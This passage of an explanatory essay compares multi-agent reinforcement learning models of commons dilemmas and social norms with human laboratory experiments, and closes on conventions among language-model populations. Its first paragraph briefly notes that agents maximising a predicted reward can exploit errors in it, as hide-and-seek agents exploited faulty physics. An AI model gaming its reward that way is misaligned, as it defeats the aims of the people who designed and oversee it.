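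The agents must also use the predicted reward in place of their own. A laboratory that controls every agent can impose this, but an independent owner whose agent earns more by overharvesting would have a reason to refuse. Because the agents now maximise a prediction, they can also exploit any error in it, as the hide-and-seek agents exploited faulty physics.

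## How well the simulations model human social norms

Caftory and colleagues want to steer artificial agents, but other researchers also hope that their simulations will help explain people. A simulation could model a human norm by reproducing a pattern that researchers have already seen in people, by predicting what people will do in untested conditions, or by identifying a cause that agents and people share. Each standard is harder to meet than the one before. A simulation can reproduce human behaviour even when the causes differ. For example, an agent may clean a river because of a term in its reward function, while a person may do so because the neighbours are watching.

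### The case for learning agents as models

Perolat and colleagues aim to describe what happens when agents learn alongside one another, not to prescribe how they should learn. They claim that their model simplifies different things from standard game theory, not that it is more realistic. Their agents cannot bargain, build a consensus or appeal to a local official. The researchers see some value in this omission because, if agents that learn only by trial and error can sometimes sustain a commons, people may need less of their intelligence to do so than theories of negotiation assume.

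Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond the Matrix* that payoff tables suit what the statistician L. J. Savage called small worlds, in which people can foresee the consequences of their choices and plan ahead. Managing a fishery or a pasture is closer to a large world, in which they have to explore. They add that a table with the options "clean" and "eat" leaves out how a group shares the work. In Cleanup, players can take turns, divide the river into sections or leave the cleaning to a few, and each solution requires different skills. Leibo and colleagues had made the same point about skills with Gathering and Wolfpack.

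The approach also produces testable claims, because people and agents can play the same game. For example, Hertz and colleagues report that agents in Allelopathic Harvest settled more often on brightly coloured berries than on dull ones. Bright pixels have larger numerical values, so the network learns about them faster. Experimenters could check whether people also favour the bright berries, and whether the preference disappears when all the colours are equally bright.

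### Fines and conversation in a human commons

The closest human counterpart to the commons game is an experiment that predates the simulation. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Holahan and colleagues had 165 people play in 33 groups of five. Each player moved a figure around a 29-by-29 grid and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back faster where more of them remained. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens, and a group that harvested with restraint could collect about 665 on average.

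Each group played six periods. In three consecutive periods, players could send text messages before the harvest, fine one another during it, or do both. In the other three, they could do neither. A fine cost the person who imposed it one token and took two from the target. About half the groups started with the restricted periods, and the rest finished with them.

Groups that began without messages or fines stripped the grid within about 90 seconds. A statistical model of all 198 periods gives these estimates of how each option changed a group's harvest, before subtracting fines:

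| Option | Change in tokens per period | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the current period | +92 | 23 |
| Fines in the current period | +4 | 22 |
| Extra effect of having both | +13 | 27 |
| Messages in the first three periods | +121 | 17 |
| Fines in the first three periods | −32 | 16 |

Conversation helped a great deal, and the benefit lasted after players could no longer talk. Many groups agreed to wait before harvesting so that the tokens could multiply. Fines alone had no clear effect on the harvest, mainly because they did not slow it. Expense mattered less, since players who could not talk imposed only about three fines per period, which cost the group about nine tokens. Players who could talk slowed down after a fine, but those who could not talk behaved like everyone else. Janssen and colleagues suggest that a player fined without explanation could not tell whether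 it was for taking too much, moving too fast or harvesting in the wrong place.

The agents' behaviour partly matches that of people. In the restricted periods, people depleted the grid faster in their second and third attempts than in their first, and Perolat's agents also did more damage as they became better harvesters. Both results fit the idea that skill makes the dilemma worse when nothing else changes.

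The results for punishment differ. Tagging helped the harvest of Perolat's agents recover by removing harvesters, which a fine cannot do. The 2018 version of Harvest is a better comparison because it had fines, and one envious agent was enough to protect the orchard. But those fines took 50 points from the target for each point the punisher lost, compared with two in the human experiment. The agents also had a long training period to learn which behaviour led to fines, whereas the people could fine one another for at most 12 minutes. The simulation may show how punishment works once everyone has learned what it is for, but it does not predict what people will do when they first encounter it.

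Conversation had the largest effect on people, and the commons game has no equivalent. Later work by Janssen, Lee and Tyson makes this omission look more serious. They found that groups did better when they could communicate, even if they had to pay to do so, and that restricting communication affected groups more than restricting what they knew about the resource and one another's actions.

### Territories by agreement

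Perolat and colleagues compare their agents' territories with those in a human experiment and write that the human ones emerged "spontaneously". This is true only in the sense that the experimenters did not impose territories. Janssen and Ostrom (2008) report in *TURFS in the lab* that participants divided up the space after talking face to face. Without such conversations, they rapidly depleted the resource in every round.

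According to Hertz and colleagues, people who could talk but not punish split the space into regions of equal size, while the agents' territories increased inequality. People who need everyone's consent have a reason to offer equal shares, but an agent that can keep others out does not. The simulation reproduces the broad pattern, since both groups ended up with territories, but they got there by different processes.

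Some of Janssen and Ostrom's participants had taken part in an earlier experiment in which private property was one way to limit harvesting. They created effective rules sooner than newcomers did, but largely copied the arrangement they already knew. Newcomers needed one more round to reach the same level of resource use and invented a wider variety of rules. *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* describes a related experiment in which half the participants paid to replace open access with private property. Perolat's agents can defend an area, but they cannot vote for a rule, pay to introduce one or bring one from another game.

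### Communities that govern a commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom worked on these experiments after studying real commons. Janssen and colleagues recount that many communities sharing forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems made their own rules and kept the resource productive, although others tried and failed or never organised at all. This field research contradicted the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 conclusion that users would inevitably ruin a shared resource unless an outside authority imposed rules.

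These findings support the modellers' decision to include space and time. Fishing communities mostly regulate where, when and how people fish, and less often how much they catch. Farmers who share an irrigation system may take turns with the water, and herders may coordinate where and when their animals graze. A model can represent such rules if its agents act in space and over time, but not if they choose only how much to take.

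The same research gives reason to doubt that the agents model people well. Communities are more likely to organise when their members depend on the resource, meet occasionally to discuss it and can make their own agreements. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), Ostrom gives trust a central role in how people cope with social dilemmas. An independent learner can come to act as if a partner were reliable, because reliable partners have brought it reward, but it cannot make or accept a promise.

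Communities also differ in many ways, so case studies alone cannot separate the effect of meetings from that of other features, such as long acquaintance. Researchers therefore added features of successful communities to laboratory games one at a time. In early experiments without a map, fines often cost groups more than they gained. Fines produced a net gain when participants could discuss whether to have them and how large to make them. The group's right to choose the size and cost of a fine was part of what made punishment work in these experiments, but the simulations usually treat both as fixed parameters.

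### People and agents in the same polluted river

The most direct comparison uses Cleanup. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) recruited 120 people to play in groups of five. After a tutorial, each group played 14 episodes, seven identifiable and seven anonymous. In the identifiable episodes, every player had a different colour, and a display showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous episodes, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own cleaning record. Half the groups started with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one. Players earned money for their points and could also give up 4 points to take 40 from someone else.

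The researchers trained 120 independent learners for each condition, with 100 million steps of experience per agent, and then tested them in 24 groups of five. The agents had an extra reward meant to represent concern for reputation:

r = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β was between 0.16 and 0.20. With α = 2.7, β = 0.18 and a group average of 10, an agent that has cleaned 6 loses 2.7 × 4 = 10.8 points, while one that has cleaned 14 loses 0.18 × 4 = 0.72. The formula has the same form as inequity aversion, but compares work instead of income.

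People and agents responded to the two conditions in the same direction on all four measures. The percentages below, calculated from the published test statistics, are the share of variation that the condition accounts for after setting aside stable differences between groups.

| Measure | Change when players are identifiable | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Higher | 39% | 78% |
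| Collective return | Higher | 22% | 87% |
| Territories in the river | Weaker | 31% | 58% |
| Turn-taking | Stronger | 9% | 71% |

The model reproduces the direction of four effects, which is impressive because the players could have organised the work differently. It matches the sizes of the effects less well, especially for turn-taking. Trained agents probably vary less from episode to episode than people do, which by itself would raise their percentages. But turn-taking was also more weakly linked to earnings among agents. A rise of 0.1 on the turn-taking scale went with about 103 more points for a group of agents and about 378 more for a human group.

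### Whether the model made a prediction

McKee and colleagues present turn-taking as a prediction they derived from the agents and then checked in people. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, describe the same result as a pattern they had observed in the human data, which the model also captured. The second paper draws on the same participants, so it is not a replication. Because the two descriptions differ, it is safer to say that the model reproduced a human pattern than that it predicted one.

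The effect of anonymity is less surprising than the turn-taking because the design makes it likely. The researchers gave agents accurate figures for everyone's cleaning in the identifiable condition but corrupted those figures in the anonymous one. An extra reward based on comparing an agent's own work with the group's cannot guide the agent well when it does not know what the group has done.

The agents learned to take turns without being programmed to, and the 2025 paper's explanation for this could yield real predictions. When a cleaner leaves the river, pollution rises and apples soon become scarcer, so other players can learn to treat the departure as a signal to take over. Dividing the river is harder to discover because five agents exploring at random will almost never stay in five separate sections long enough to learn that this works. People do not start at random, but habits from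 other video games may lead them to explore the whole map.

If this explanation is right, agents and people should both find it easier to stick to one channel on a map where walls split the river into five, each with its own entrance from the orchard, and turn-taking should decline. Researchers could train the agents on this map and publish the expected result before inviting people to play. A match would meet the second standard much more convincingly than the existing data do.

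### Whether reputation is the cause

The 2025 paper argues that its model is the only one so far that reproduces the effect of anonymity. Other methods that produce cooperation in Cleanup, such as inequity aversion and social influence, do not depend on agents recognizing one another, so hiding identities should not affect them. The paper does not claim that concern for reputation necessarily explains why people cooperated.

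The reputation reward depends only on the agent's own cleaning and the group's average, not on players' identities. If an experimenter hid the players' colours but displayed the average, the reward could still be calculated in full, so agents should have much the same incentive to clean. People who clean to look good would have less reason to, because nobody could tell that they had done it. The published experiment hid both the colours and the figures in the anonymous condition, so it cannot show whether people respond as the agents would or clean to look good.

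Punishment could also explain the effect. When players are identifiable, others can remember who stayed in the orchard and fine them later, so people may have cleaned to avoid fines. Repeating the experiment without the fining tool would show how much of the effect remains. Without such tests, the model's explanation of human cooperation in Cleanup is possible, but the evidence does not strongly favour it over the alternatives.

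### Starting with nothing and learning slowly

Critics can object that people bring language, culture and expectations to a game, while the agents start with random networks. The modellers reply that this is deliberate, because it shows which behaviour can be learned by trial and error alone. That is a good answer when the agents succeed, but their failure does not show whether people succeed through culture, language or some other ability that the agents lack.

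In the Cleanup study, the extra reward builds in cleaning as the activity on which agents compare themselves. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge in 2025 that they assume common knowledge of a norm that people should clean. The simulation can therefore show how a group organises itself around that norm, but not how the norm arises. The researchers suggest combining the model with the learned sanctions of Vinitsky and colleagues, and with competition between groups to weed out norms that bring no benefit.

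A separate problem is that each agent had 100 million steps of practice, while the people had a tutorial and 14 episodes. One reply is that the training stands for everything a person learned before entering the laboratory. If so, researchers may compare fully trained agents with people, but they should not use the course of training, such as the agents' long decline and recovery in the commons game, to predict how or how quickly a human group will develop.

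Agents also lack some human learning biases. Hertz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people playing a foraging game learned norms faster when the norms involved acting rather than holding back, and when the outcome was harmful rather than beneficial. Modellers could add such biases, but each addition strengthens the next objection.

### Many rewards that lead to one outcome

Researchers have increased cooperation in Cleanup by giving agents guilt about unequal payoffs, evolved reward networks, rewards for influencing others, or concern for reputation. Each mechanism has weights that researchers can adjust. Because so many mechanisms can produce cooperation in the game, that result is weak evidence that any one of them explains how people behave.

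Hughes and colleagues propose narrowing the set of candidate models by collecting stylised facts, the economists' term for regularities that any acceptable model should reproduce. The two they offer so far are that people cooperate in Cleanup when they can identify one another and track contributions, and that they largely stop when they are anonymous. Details of how groups share the work could also help. McKee and colleagues note that earlier agents divided the work differently in space and time depending on which extra reward they had. Two models that predict equally clean rivers may therefore make different predictions about who cleans and when.

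A fair test requires researchers to fix the weights before they look at new human data and to test rival models under the same conditions. The 2025 paper argues from the formulas that inequity-averse agents would not respond to anonymity. This is plausible, but training the agents with and without anonymity would be better evidence. Trained agents can behave differently from what formulas imply, as they did in Externality Mushrooms, where they failed to learn a strategy that was in their own interest.

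### When a regularity is a norm

People can all behave the same way without following a social norm. Everyone may carry an umbrella when it rains, for example, but nobody owes it to the others. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they should follow it and may penalize them if they don't. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative one. A convention such as driving on the left needs only the first, because a driver who expects others to keep left already has enough reason to do the same.

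Janssen's participants seemed to expect each other to follow norms. When they could talk, the main reason they gave for fining someone was a broken agreement. They also scolded those they considered free-riders. The agents in the commons game did not follow any such standard when they tagged each other.

The agents with taboos come closer to modeling human norms, although their designers reward them for punishing. Vinitsky's agents come closer still, since each learns to predict what the group disapproves of. But that prediction affects only the reward for firing the punishment beam. An agent starts to plant the right berries because agents that plant them get hit by the beam less often, not because it represents what the others think it ought to do.

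*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo and others, holds instead that people mostly act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one. A standard is normative because people share a pattern of encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour. On this view, a community can have a norm without its members reasoning about one another's beliefs. Vinitsky's agents would then have a simple norm, but the commons agents still would not, because they hit others regardless of what those others have done.

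This is a reasonable reply, since people follow many norms out of habit and struggle to explain them. But norms should change differently under the two accounts. If beliefs about what others expect matter in their own right, news can change behaviour at once, whereas agents trained only by hits must first experience a new pattern of hits. Learning from sanctions alone does not explain why, in Janssen's experiment, a short exchange of messages changed how people harvested in the next period, or why groups that had talked without using fines kept most of the benefit when they could no longer talk.

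Fines even seemed to weaken such agreements. Among groups that had been able both to talk and to fine, the harvest fell in the final three periods in those that had used fines, but not in those that had not. The groups chose whether to fine, so those with weaker agreements may simply have fined more. Still, anyone who models a norm as consisting only of sanctions would have to explain why agreement lasted better among groups that did not use them.

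### Conventions among language models

Language models can respond to news, and they start with some culture. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had such models interact repeatedly and choose among labels. Groups settled on shared labels without anyone imposing them.

The researchers also found that a group could favour a particular label even when its members had shown no preference in tests before they interacted. The bias developed as the agents built up different memories of their encounters. It persisted when the researchers changed the prompt and the labels, and it appeared in models without fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

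Using language models as agents answers the objection about culture, but when the models behave as people do, they may be reproducing what they have read. Their training text includes people describing conventions, following them and writing about coordination games. Experiments with agents that learn from random weights can at least show that a behaviour does not depend on human examples. Removing a language model's fine-tuning does not restore that advantage, because the underlying model has still learned from human text.

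A language model may predict what a person would choose in a familiar situation simply because its training text contains the answer. It is weaker evidence than it looks for why people converge, because the text already contains the result of that process. The collective bias is more informative because it comes from the interactions rather than from a preference that each model already shows. But those interactions still depend on how the models interpret their memories, which they also learned from human text. Showing that people develop the same bias would require human groups to play the same game, with labels new to both the people and the models.

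A shared label is also only a convention in Bicchieri's sense, because each agent gains by matching the others and needs no view about what anyone ought to do. To test for a norm, researchers could let a group settle on a label and then offer one member a larger reward for using a different one. The group would have something closer to a norm if the others gave up some of their own reward to object, and if the member gave up the extra reward when told that they would object. Running the same test with people would show whether the models had copied the human response or only the words that usually go with it.
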